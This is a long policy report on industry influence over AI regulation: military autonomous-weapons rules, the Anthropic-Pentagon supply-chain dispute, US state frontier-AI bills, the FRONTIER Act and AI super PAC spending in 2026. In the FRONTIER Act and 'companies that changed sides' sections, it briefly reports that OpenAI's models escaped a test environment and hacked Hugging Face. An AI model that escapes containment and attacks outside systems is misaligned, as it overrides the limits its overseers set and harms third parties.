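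People also move between companies and the Pentagon. Michael Obadal left Anduril to become under secretary of the Army in 2025. Caroline Zier, a former deputy chief of staff to the defence secretary, became head of national security strategy projects at OpenAI. Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that OpenAI supports legislation on the riskiest military uses of AI, so a company that hires a former official doesn't necessarily want fewer rules.

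Advisory boards give companies a more direct role. In September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth set up Project Meridian to recommend which technologies the armed forces should pursue. Its leaders are Anduril founder Palmer Luckey; Elon Musk, whose company xAI sells AI to the Pentagon; and former House Speaker Newt Gingrich. Three watchdog groups sued, alleging that the panel broke the law requiring open meetings and balanced membership. IBTimes UK's *Judge Calls Elon Musk and Pete Hegseth's Pentagon Panel 'Entirely Opaque'* (2026) reports that in November a judge ordered the Pentagon to preserve the panel's records. The lawsuit continues, and outsiders cannot yet tell whether the panel has discussed limits on autonomy.

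Companies can also seek political support by promising jobs. Anduril is building a factory in Ohio that it says will employ about 4,000 people, which gives the state's politicians a reason to want orders for its drones. Such promises don't always secure funding. In June the House Armed Services Committee cut nearly $137 million from research on drones that fly alongside fighter jets, a programme for which Anduril is building a prototype, according to MeriTalk's *House Armed Services Committee Advances $1.15T Defense Bill After Marathon Markup*.

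Manufacturers often say publicly that their weapons keep a "human in the loop". Simmons-Edler and colleagues argue that the phrase is losing its meaning, because it can describe a person who presses a button with little idea of what the weapon is doing or why. Manufacturers and governments are also vague about whether weapons have attacked without human oversight. That vagueness helps them in Geneva, where delegates are debating how much human control is enough.

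### The industry's case

The best military argument for autonomy is that an enemy can make a remotely piloted drone useless by jamming its radio link, but a drone that finds its own target can keep going. *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons*, an opinion article in Transformer, adds that these weapons can make up for a shortage of soldiers and that an army can accept losing them if they are cheap. Blanchard, who wrote it, works at SIPRI and supports regulation, so he is not making the case to sell a product.

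Cheap weapons could also help deter an invasion. An attacker that expects to face thousands of drones may decide its losses would be too high, even if the defender has a small army. Kratos, an American company, says it can build several hundred of its Valkyrie combat drones a year for $2 million to $5 million each, far less than a crewed fighter costs.

Luckey also argues that there is no moral high ground in using a landmine that can't tell a school bus from a Russian armoured vehicle when a smarter weapon could. Industry leaders say rivals will build these weapons whatever the West does. According to Simmons-Edler and colleagues, China and Russia have said they will start automating their forces on a large scale between 2028 and 2030.

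The same researchers make the strongest objection to the argument that autonomous weapons save soldiers' lives. A government that can attack without losing its own people faces less opposition at home and may start more wars. Better technology doesn't solve that problem, because a more capable weapon replaces more soldiers.

Much of the industry's case is compatible with the campaign's proposal, which would allow a jammed drone to attack a tank within a limited area and time. The two sides disagree about weapons that target people. Infantry do much of the fighting in Ukraine, and an army that gave up autonomous attacks on them would lose a real advantage.

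### What American rules require

The 2023 version of Pentagon Directive 3000.09 allows autonomous weapons. It keeps the 2012 standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment", which doesn't require a person to approve each target. Senior officials have to review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before use. Some supervised defensive systems are exempt, and the deputy secretary of defence can waive the review when the need is urgent.

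In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee added a framework for autonomous weapons to its draft of the 2027 defence bill. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes the text, most of which came from the Democratic senators Jack Reed and Chris Coons. The framework would put the review process into law, so a defence secretary could no longer abolish it alone. It would require that operators can supervise a weapon, intervene and take manual control, and that the weapon records how it selected its targets. The Pentagon would collect data on failures and near misses. The bill would also ban using AI for any decision to launch a nuclear weapon.

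The committee's Republican majority accepted these rules in a bill that directs the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. The Pentagon has also proposed a two-thirds budget cut for the office that would test whether the weapons work as expected, which may leave the office without enough staff to do the testing.

In July the House passed a different bill, by 219 votes to 206, that includes a programme for reporting AI incidents. The Senate couldn't start debating its own version because a procedural vote failed, 50 to 46, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. Democrats were objecting to military action against Iran and the size of the budget, not to the rules on autonomy. In mid-November the two chambers still had to agree on a final text. If they don't, the framework may return next year, because Democrats won both chambers in the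 midterm elections and Reed is in line to chair the committee, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026).

The Pentagon is preparing a new Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer. Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* reports that it should be in place by October 2027, although support for it in Congress is doubtful. A permanent command would have its own reasons to ask for more autonomous weapons, regardless of what manufacturers did.

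### Anthropic's two limits

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the company won a Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for military users always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) describes these terms as purely contractual. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and couldn't see how the Pentagon used the model.

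In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of its model, Claude. Anthropic dropped most of its other restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare and that surveillance law had not anticipated what AI can do. He didn't argue that autonomous weapons were always wrong, and he offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services include the "any lawful use" clause.

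Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said no supplier could have a veto over the Pentagon. He threatened to declare the company a supply chain risk, a label the government uses to keep untrustworthy products out of its systems, if it did not accept the clause by 5 p.m. on 27 February. He also threatened to use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to provide Claude without the restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that Anthropic is a danger to national security and the second that it is essential.

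Amodei refused. About an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth then announced that defence contractors could not do any business with the company, including business unrelated to the military. He issued the formal designation on 3 March, and the Pentagon gave itself 180 days to remove Claude from its systems.

The Pentagon denied that it wanted the weapons Anthropic was worried about. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said it did not want to develop autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement", according to WFMD, a Maryland radio station. It may have fought so hard over the clause because it wanted to decide for itself and keep its options open. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from a think tank close to Trump, Thayer (2026) argues that a supplier the military depends on can't reserve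 control over lawful uses. Otherwise, an officer might discover during a battle that the contract forbids an order. Amodei also answers to his company's board and shareholders rather than to voters, as elected officials do.

### What the other developers did

OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of Trump's order. It said it had the same concerns as Anthropic, but it accepted use for "all lawful purposes". The contract language it published barred the military from using its model to direct autonomous weapons independently where law or Pentagon policy requires human control. Because Directive 3000.09 doesn't require a person to approve each target, that limit is no stricter than whatever policy is in force. OpenAI used broader wording in its principles of July 2026, which state that its contracts allow no use of its technology to direct autonomous weapons.

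Axios reported in February that xAI had accepted the Pentagon's standard for classified work. Google had already revised its principles in February 2025 to remove a promise not to build AI for weapons. The Pentagon therefore had other suppliers, which weakened Anthropic's position. The American suppliers that renounced landmines in 1997 had also been unable to change the Pentagon's policy.

Some of the industry nevertheless supported Anthropic in a court brief filed in April (Industry Trade Associations, 2026). Any company that sells to the government has reason to fear being blacklisted over a contract dispute, so this support doesn't mean they wanted limits on weapons.

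### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for the company in March and again, after a full review, on 27 August. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and had denied it a hearing. The law in that case concerns an "adversary" who might sabotage a system, and she found no evidence that Anthropic would do so. The Pentagon had even kept negotiating a contract with the company after announcing the ban.

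The federal appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result under the other law. It refused in April to suspend the designation and upheld it on 25 September by two votes to one. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that this law covers anyone who might "manipulate" how a product works, and that the majority applied it to the restrictions Anthropic trains into Claude. The judges accepted that the company might have "noble intentions" but held that its motives didn't matter, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). They also found that the Pentagon had acted because of the contract dispute, not because of what Anthropic said in public.

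Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, warning that the government could now give this label to any contractor that enforces a lawful restriction the government dislikes. In October, 17 former national security officials made a similar argument when they asked the full court to rehear the case. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* reports their concern that developers would stop building in safeguards.

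Anthropic had requested that rehearing on 13 October, and the government opposed it on 18 November. The court had not yet decided on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that it would probably agree to hear the case, because it had reversed three rulings in favour of the executive since 2018.

Neither court ruled on whether the limits were wise. Even Lin wrote that the Pentagon is free to choose its suppliers, so a company can refuse to sell for a particular use but can't stop the military from buying elsewhere. Only a law or a treaty would bind the military regardless of supplier.

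### Does profit explain the deadlock?

The Anthropic dispute is evidence that sellers do not always want fewer limits, but Anthropic is not a typical seller. Investors reportedly valued it at more than $900 billion after its exclusion, as the appeals court noted, so it could afford to lose a $200 million agreement. A company that sells mainly weapons could not take the same risk. The dispute is better evidence of what the buyer wants, because the Pentagon insisted on its freedom of action when a supplier asked it to accept limits.

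Sellers' profits, military demand and rivalry between states are also hard to separate. Anduril develops many products with its own money and then persuades armed forces to buy them, so a seller can create some of the demand. Rivalry adds to that demand because each side's purchases give the other a reason to buy more.

Profit explains Russia's conduct poorly. Russia already opposed new rules in 2017, when it had few if any sales to protect. That year it told the other CCW members that the lack of working examples was the main problem in discussing autonomous weapons. Its army has since used large numbers of Lancet attack drones in Ukraine, which gives the government a military reason to refuse limits. Russia has also obstructed the CCW over observers and procedure, so part of its conduct may have little to do with weapons.

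It is harder to tell whether Russia mainly wants the weapons for its own war or mainly fears that its rivals will have them. A government driven only by rivalry should accept a ban that binds everyone and that it can verify. Nobody has been able to offer Russia such a ban, because compliance is hard to verify. Blanchard attributes the impasse partly to distrust between states, and this distrust would have the same effect even if no company made a profit.

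Commercial influence is more plausible in Washington. Investors and executives from the weapons business have close ties to the Trump administration, and Donald Trump Jr. is a partner in 1789 Capital, which has invested in Anduril. The United States also turned against the General Assembly's resolutions on autonomous weapons after Trump returned to office. But President Biden's administration also opposed a binding treaty, and Trump's distrusts international agreements in general. The industry's allies and a different foreign policy arrived with the same president, so the timing of the votes can't show which mattered.

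Comparing countries helps only a little in judging how much arms sellers influence governments. Britain and Turkey export arms and resisted binding rules in November, but Italy, which also exports them, had signed the October appeal for negotiations, so having an arms industry doesn't determine a government's position. The states that formally proposed negotiations mostly have small arms industries and less need of the weapons, so it is hard to separate the sellers' influence from the army's.

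Documents would be better evidence. If the records of Project Meridian showed that executives had asked the government to reject particular treaty language, and American negotiators later rejected it, that would support the commercial explanation. The evidence would be stronger if military officers had been willing to accept the language, as some were willing to accept the Geneva Protocol in the 1920s.

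If the Senate's defence bill passes, American manufacturers will have to build weapons that people can supervise and stop. Similar requirements in a treaty would then cost them little extra, and they might gain if the treaty also bound foreign competitors. If the United States still refused those requirements in Geneva, the cost to manufacturers would probably not be the reason.

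## How have frontier AI bills fared against the companies?

Between 2024 and 2026, legislatures in California, New York and Illinois passed four bills on frontier AI. California's governor vetoed the first, SB 1047. The other three became law, two of them without their strictest clauses. Every draft is public, so it is easier than in Geneva to see what changed while companies were objecting. It is often harder to find out who asked for a particular change.

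### SB 1047

Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024, with support from Encode and the political arm of the Center for AI Safety. The bill would have barred developers of the largest models from releasing one that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass deaths from a biological weapon. Developers would also have needed to be able to shut a model down completely and, later, to have a yearly outside audit. According to CSIS, companies that rented out large computing clusters would have had to check their customers' identities. Experts told CSIS that even firm supporters of AI safety in Europe would have found the bill too burdensome.

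OpenAI, Google, Meta and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed SB 1047. OpenAI argued that frontier AI should be regulated by federal law and that the bill could drive engineers and companies out of California. Developers who let anyone download their models feared being held liable for what other people did with modified copies. Nancy Pelosi and several other California Democrats in Congress also opposed the bill. Elon Musk, who owns xAI, supported it.

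Anthropic asked for amendments, and in August 2024 Wiener accepted many of them. He dropped a proposed state agency for frontier models and most of the attorney general's power to sue a careless developer before any harm occurred. Anthropic then told Governor Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but didn't formally endorse it. OpenAI, Google and Meta still opposed the bill, and Newsom vetoed it that September.

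Newsom's stated objection was that the bill ignored smaller models, which is an argument for a broader law. The companies wanted a narrower law or none, so either their lobbying had little effect on him or his stated reason wasn't his main one.

### What California and New York gave up

Wiener's next bill, SB 53, left out the shutdown duty and the rules for computing clusters, and mainly required companies to disclose what they were doing about severe risks. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* that OpenAI still lobbied against it. In an August 2025 letter to Newsom, the company warned about the cost of state rules for small firms: "Large firms can absorb those costs; early-stage teams often cannot." It also asked California to accept compliance with federal or European arrangements instead.

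The final text partly met both objections. Most of its duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, and the state may accept federal incident reporting in place of its own. The legislature also dropped the annual audits, but some of its other changes made the bill stricter. CSIS notes that SB 53 was the first of the state bills to cover loss of control, and that the final version lowered the death toll that counts as a catastrophe from 100 to 50.

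In New York, Assembly member Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes sponsored the RAISE Act, which the legislature passed in June 2025. Technology trade groups and investors said it would burden AI companies and slow innovation. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated changes to the bill before signing it in December. The changes removed a ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation, and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones.

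The signed law also lacks the outside audits and whistleblower protections that earlier versions contained. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, attributes the loss of the audits to months of negotiations with "heavy industry influence". CSIS considers the loss of whistleblower protections a missed opportunity, because they cost companies little and help regulators learn about dangers early.

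New York provides the best evidence that opposition weakened a state law. Both chambers had already passed the stricter text, so opponents only had to persuade Governor Hochul. But she may also have weakened it because President Trump was threatening to act against state AI laws, and a law that matched California's was easier to defend as the start of a common standard.

### Illinois keeps its audits

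Illinois legislators considered several bills in the spring of 2026. OpenAI backed one, SB 3444, which experts told Fortune (2026) was markedly weak on companies' liability for a catastrophe and unlikely to pass. Senator Mary Edly-Allen and Representative Daniel Didech sponsored another, SB 315, which the advocacy group Secure AI helped shape. SB 315 combined California's disclosure rules with the yearly audits that California and New York had dropped.

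Anthropic says it was the first AI developer to support Illinois's SB 315, according to WIRED's *Illinois Lawmakers Just Passed America’s Strongest AI Safety Bill*. OpenAI also supported it. The trade groups NetChoice, CCIA, TechNet and Chamber of Progress objected to the bill's audits, mainly because there were no certified auditors or agreed standards for them to apply. Chamber of Progress, whose partners include Google, Amazon and Apple, told WIRED that the bill was "all liability and no standards".

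NetChoice's *NC Testimony opposing Illinois SB 315* (2026) asked legislators to reject the bill or at least remove the audits, and warned that frontier AI development would move to other states. That warning was weak because Illinois had little frontier AI development to lose. The lack of auditing standards is a more serious objection, because an auditor without an accepted method may approve almost anything.

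The sponsors kept the requirement but gave developers and auditors more time. WTTW News' *Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances* reports that amendments moved the deadline from 2027 to 2028 and clarified that the bill created no civil liability. Both supporters and sceptics had asked for amendments, including the state's emergency agency, Secure AI, Anthropic and Senate Republicans.

The House passed SB 315 unanimously, and only five senators voted against it (Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*). Scott Wisor of Secure AI told Dougherty that the next step would be for outsiders to judge whether a model is ready for release.

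| Bill and sponsors | Strictest demands | Main opponents and their argument | What the sponsors gave up | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California (Wiener) | No release of unreasonably dangerous models; full shutdown; yearly audits | OpenAI, Google, Meta and investors: a federal matter, and a threat to innovation and open models | A new state agency; most lawsuits before harm occurs | Veto, September 2024 |
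| SB 53, California (Wiener) | Yearly audits; penalties up to $10 million | OpenAI and trade groups: differing state rules are costly | The audits; nine-tenths of the maximum penalty | Law, September 2025 |
| RAISE Act, New York (Bores and Gounardes) | No release of unreasonably dangerous models; penalties up to $30 million | Trade groups and investors: a burden on AI companies | The release ban; audits; nine-tenths of the maximum penalties | Law, December 2025 |
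| SB 315, Illinois (Edly-Allen and Didech) | Yearly audits | NetChoice, CCIA, TechNet and Chamber of Progress: no standards or certified auditors | One year's delay | Law, July 2026 |

Audits allow the closest comparison between the three laws. Industry groups fought audit requirements in each state and lost only in Illinois, where two leading developers supported the bill. That support probably helped, because legislators could point to companies willing to pay for an audit. But Illinois also passed its law after Anthropic withheld its Mythos model as too dangerous, an example Didech used to argue for the law. And most developers covered by the Illinois law already had to meet similar disclosure rules elsewhere, so the audit was the main new cost.

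### The president's order against state laws

After the Senate rejected the moratorium on state AI laws by 99 votes to 1, the White House tried to restrain the states without Congress. On 11 December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order told the Commerce Department to identify "onerous" laws and withhold some broadband money from states that had them. It also gave tasks to the Federal Trade Commission and the Federal Communications Commission.

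An executive order can't override a state law by itself, because preemption must rest on a law passed by Congress. *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026) collects objections from both parties. Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, said that "an executive order can't block states". Steve Bannon, who had helped defeat the moratorium, called the order "entirely unenforceable".

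The Justice Department set up its task force in January 2026. By May, the Commerce Department's review and the steps assigned to the FTC and FCC had stalled, according to National Law Review. In July, the FTC argued in a proposed policy statement that federal rules override laws like Colorado's AI Act where the two conflict. The privacy group EPIC replied that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law. New York and Illinois have enacted frontier AI laws since the order.

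The administration had more effect in two other states. In Colorado, xAI and the Justice Department sued over the state's AI Act, a 2024 law about automated decisions in areas such as hiring. In May 2026, before any court had ruled, the state replaced it with a milder law based on notices to the public. According to Broadband Breakfast, EPIC complained that the new version dropped important safety and testing requirements. The lawsuits may have hastened the change, but Governor Jared Polis had expressed reservations about the original law when he signed it.

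Utah's HB 286, sponsored by Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator who once worked at Google, would have required large developers to publish safety plans and, for popular chatbots, plans to protect children. It cleared a House committee without dissent. On 12 February the White House wrote to the state Senate's Republican leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill then died in the Senate.

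That fits the finding by Baumgartner and colleagues that the White House's position predicts results better than lobbying money does. Utah's Republican leaders had more reason to respect Trump's wishes than Democratic leaders in New York or Illinois did. Fiefia opposed the White House and still defeated a sitting Republican state senator in the June primary, with 69.5% of the vote. He plans to bring the bill back.

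### Audits in return for a freeze

In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". On 4 June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page draft of the Great American AI Act. It would require large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and hire licensed auditors, who would check every six months whether the companies followed the frameworks and whether the frameworks were good enough. In return, states could not regulate the development of AI models for three years, although they could still regulate how people used them.

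According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, Trahan's office said the bill would "federalize" the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois, though the text didn't distinguish that from preempting them. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports that the new federal duties would also expire after three years unless Congress renewed them.

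Few organised groups supported both parts of this trade. NetChoice supported the effort in general but objected to its "aggressive auditing regime". The Alliance for Secure AI, a safety group, praised the attention to catastrophic risk but opposed the freeze. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation called preemption a "generational mistake", and his group ran advertisements against it in Trahan's home state.

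Opposition soon spread beyond safety groups. House Democrats rejected the draft within hours of its release, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reports that the leaders of a teachers' union and a flight attendants' union answered with a "hard no", and that the conservative Republican Chip Roy called preemption a "non-starter". On 16 June, 203 state legislators from 42 states wrote to oppose the freeze.

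Unions and state legislators had also fought the moratorium, which offered them no federal rules in return. The new draft included federal rules, but they addressed catastrophic risk, and most of these opponents had other concerns. They also doubted that the rules would be enforced. J.B. Branch of the consumer group Public Citizen said the duties would be "just words on paper" without federal staff to enforce them.

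### The FRONTIER Act

On 23 July Obernolte and Trahan introduced the draft's safety rules as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. That week OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models.

The new bill preempts less than the draft did, because it covers only state laws on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. States could still protect children and regulate businesses that use AI. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office (2026) lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as examples of the laws the bill is meant to displace, and gives no end date for the preemption.

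The bill would cover more developers than the June draft. Any company that trains a model above the compute threshold would have to report on the model's risks and on serious incidents, even if it had no revenue. The yearly compliance audit would start at $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI development spending over three years. But only companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in such spending would need a verifier to judge whether their safeguards were adequate. The draft set that threshold at $500 million in revenue.

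The Commerce Department's power to suspend a dangerous model is the largest addition. A provisional order could last 45 days and a final one 90 days, with renewal only if the danger persisted. Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day. The clause would also bar other federal officials from restricting a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. The sponsors left out the June draft's whistleblower protections.

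Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that developed the idea of licensed verifiers, welcomed the bill. It wants the government to have milder powers that officials could use before a catastrophe is imminent. Trahan's office quoted nine organisations praising the bill, and CCIA was not among them.

*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that in September Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing in November and a full House vote in December. Then the Democrats won both chambers in the midterm elections. On 19 November Trahan proposed switching to floor preemption, which would leave more protective state laws in place. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Politico reported that she might go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. The new version would also require disclosure and audits when AI systems help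 build their successors with little human involvement.

Trahan's change removes the industry's main reason to accept the bill. Trade groups want a single standard, but developers would have to follow both the federal rules and any stricter state rules. Courts might also struggle to decide which law protects people better if, for example, a state sets a shorter reporting deadline but requires a weaker audit.

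The change should make the bill more attractive to the unions, state legislators and safety groups that opposed the June draft, but their support may not be enough. If this Congress doesn't pass the bill before its term ends in January, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will hold 56 seats in the new Senate, so they will need at least four Republicans to reach the 60 votes required to end debate on most bills, and Trump could still veto the result.

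### Companies that changed sides

OpenAI's position has changed more than Anthropic's. Anthropic gave SB 1047 qualified support and endorsed SB 53 in September 2025. CX Today's *OpenAI’s Push on Regulation Could Change How CX Teams Buy and Govern* quotes Anthropic as saying it had considered "the lessons learned" from California's earlier attempt. OpenAI opposed both bills, then supported SB 315 in Illinois. In August 2026, after models hacked Hugging Face during a test, OpenAI asked California to make SB 53 stricter by requiring developers to monitor new models for dangerous behaviour during training and testing.

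On 9 September Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, called for mandatory national rules on testing, outside assessment, cybersecurity and incident reporting. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026), he also endorsed four Californian bills and wrote that OpenAI had reconsidered some of them after a recent jump in AI capabilities. Governor Newsom signed two of the four, on independent assessors and AI auditors, according to The Star's *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026). Lehane lists SB 53 among the laws OpenAI "has supported" but does not mention that the company lobbied against it in 2025.

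Trade groups still oppose rules that some large developers accept. They also represent companies that don't build frontier models, and those companies may fear that a law for a few developers will later apply to them. Democratic representative Sam Liccardo, whose district covers much of Silicon Valley, told Saxena that large developers and safety advocates already agree on disclosure and outside audits. So legislators can no longer assume that a trade group speaks for OpenAI or Anthropic.

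The White House found a commitment that more companies would accept. On 29 September Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary accord with Trump on internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee safety. The Associated Press reported that the companies had agreed to police themselves. Signing is weak evidence that a company wants a law, since both supporters and opponents of the state bills signed. The accord may still matter in Congress, where opponents of the FRONTIER Act can argue that companies have already agreed to audits.

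### The fight in Brussels

Companies have also divided over the EU's AI Act. The Act states the duties of general-purpose model developers in broad terms and leaves the details to a code of practice that companies may sign. According to CSIS, industry argued during the drafting that compulsory outside evaluation went beyond the Act. Yoshua Bengio, who helped write the code, replied that companies should not "grade their own homework". The final code, published in July 2025, requires outside evaluation except when a model is similar to one already considered safe or the developer can't find qualified evaluators.

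OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. A company that refuses is still bound by the Act and has to show in some other way that it complies. So the code's opponents weakened a clause without removing it, as happened with the audit deadline in Illinois.

Businesses won more on the Act's rules for high-risk uses, such as software that sorts job applications. In July 2025 more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the AI developer Mistral, asked for a two-year pause in the Act's main duties. The European Commission proposed a delay that November, and it took effect in July 2026. Most high-risk duties moved from August 2026 to December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products moved from August 2027 to August 2028. Another reason for the delay was that the technical standards companies were supposed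 to follow were late.

Dür and colleagues found that business struggles in Brussels once the Commission has proposed a law. Here the Commission itself proposed the delay, and its control of the agenda helped the companies. The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* notes that OpenAI was asking Washington for something close to the rules that Brussels had just agreed to cut back.

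### When does a company's support mean that a bill is weak?

A company may support a bill because the bill places little burden on it. OpenAI's support for SB 3444 in Illinois fits that explanation, since experts considered the bill lenient toward developers. Much of the support for laws that require safety frameworks fits it too, since the leading developers were already publishing such frameworks. A sponsor who wins a company's support by removing a clause should ask how much the clause would have burdened the company.

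OpenAI opposed SB 53 in 2025 but wanted to strengthen it a year later, so its interests or beliefs must have changed. By then, its own models had caused a public security failure, and it needed to reassure regulators, customers and investors. It had also started adopting new safeguards, which it said had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". A rule that made its rivals adopt the same safeguards would reduce its competitive disadvantage.

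Darren Kimura, who runs the AI company AI Squared, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the stricter rules could become a "moat" that protects OpenAI from newer competitors. This is less of a concern while SB 53's main duties start at $500 million in revenue, which few start-ups earn. It would matter more under the FRONTIER Act, which has no minimum revenue for its basic duties. Kimura accepts that the rules could protect OpenAI and still be necessary. OpenAI's motive matters less to legislators than whether the rule works, though it helps them predict which clauses the company will resist.

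Those seem to be clauses that would let someone outside the company stop a release. CBS News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman meets with lawmakers* (2026) reports that in June 2026 Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, lobbied members of Congress against requiring government approval before release. Three months later Lehane wrote that governments should set shared standards for when development should slow or stop. That goes further than disclosure, but he did not say that a government should be able to enforce a stop, and he did not endorse any particular federal bill.

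Supporting a strict-sounding rule can also carry little risk for a company if nobody can yet apply it. The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, makes this criticism of the federal plan that OpenAI published in June. The plan's most important requirements, including tests for severe risks and outside audits, rely on methods that don't exist yet. A company can safely endorse them for some years, unless the law also specifies what applies in the meantime.

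The FRONTIER Act's suspension orders would be a better test of OpenAI's support, because they could take a model off the market immediately. If OpenAI backed the clause allowing them and also accepted stricter state laws, its support would be hard to dismiss as a way of getting a weak bill.

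## What did AI campaign money achieve in the 2026 US elections?

While Congress argued over the FRONTIER Act, AI executives and investors funded two rival networks of super PACs to influence who would sit in the next Congress. Leading the Future wanted light federal rules for AI, and Public First wanted strict ones.

### Two networks

Leading the Future started in August 2025 and wants a single national rulebook that overrides state laws. It supports Democrats through the super PAC Think Big and Republicans through another, American Mission. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, gave the network $25 million each. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife gave another $25 million. By April 2026 the network said it had raised more than $140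 million (Axios, *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up*, 2026).

Public First followed a few months later, led by two former members of Congress, Democrat Brad Carson and Republican Chris Stewart. It wants frontier developers to disclose more about their models and opposes preemption of state laws. It has a super PAC for each party and a nonprofit, Public First Action, which Scripps News reports raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic.

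*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic barred the use of its gifts on elections. Yet *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (Axios, 2026) reports that Public First Action passed nearly $10 million to an affiliated super PAC in a single reporting period. That money may have come from other donors, but a large gift for other purposes lets a group spend more of its other money on campaigns.

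Both networks therefore rest largely on money from the AI industry. WYSU (2026) quotes Molly White, a researcher who tracks technology companies' election spending, saying the contest "really mirrors the corporate competition between OpenAI and Anthropic". The results can't show how a campaign for AI safety would do without an AI company's backing.

### The strategy borrowed from crypto

Leading the Future copied Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC. In 2024 the industry spent about $40 million on the Ohio Senate race to unseat the Democrat Sherrod Brown, a critic of crypto. Brown lost, and Fairshake took credit. Brian Armstrong, head of the crypto exchange Coinbase, said that "being anti-crypto is a good way to end your career" (White, 2026, *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*).

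The threat was meant for other politicians. A super PAC doesn't have to defeat every opponent if spending heavily to defeat one persuades the rest to keep quiet. Fairshake also gave smaller sums to likely winners in both parties, to reward or buy their loyalty.

Election results are a poor measure of whether threatening legislators with campaign spending works, because the threat succeeds when they decide not to introduce a bill, and nobody records those decisions. Failures are easier to see. Brown won his 2026 Senate race even though the crypto industry spent $64 million to keep him from returning to the Senate.

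### The campaign against Alex Bores

Leading the Future's first target was Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's RAISE Act, who was running for Congress in Manhattan. The network spent a little over $8 million against him in the Democratic primary, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Published totals for his side range from about $13 million to $19 million, partly because some include other groups that favour AI safety. Bores lost the 23 June primary to Micah Lasher, a fellow member of the state assembly. With 85% of the vote counted, Lasher had 39.1% and Bores 35%, according to HR NEWS (2026).

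Lasher would have been hard to beat even if there had been no AI money in the race. He was the favourite, and both Governor Hochul and the retiring incumbent, Jerry Nadler, had endorsed him. Former mayor Michael Bloomberg put $10 million into supporting him. The two sides spent similar amounts if Bloomberg's money is added to Leading the Future's.

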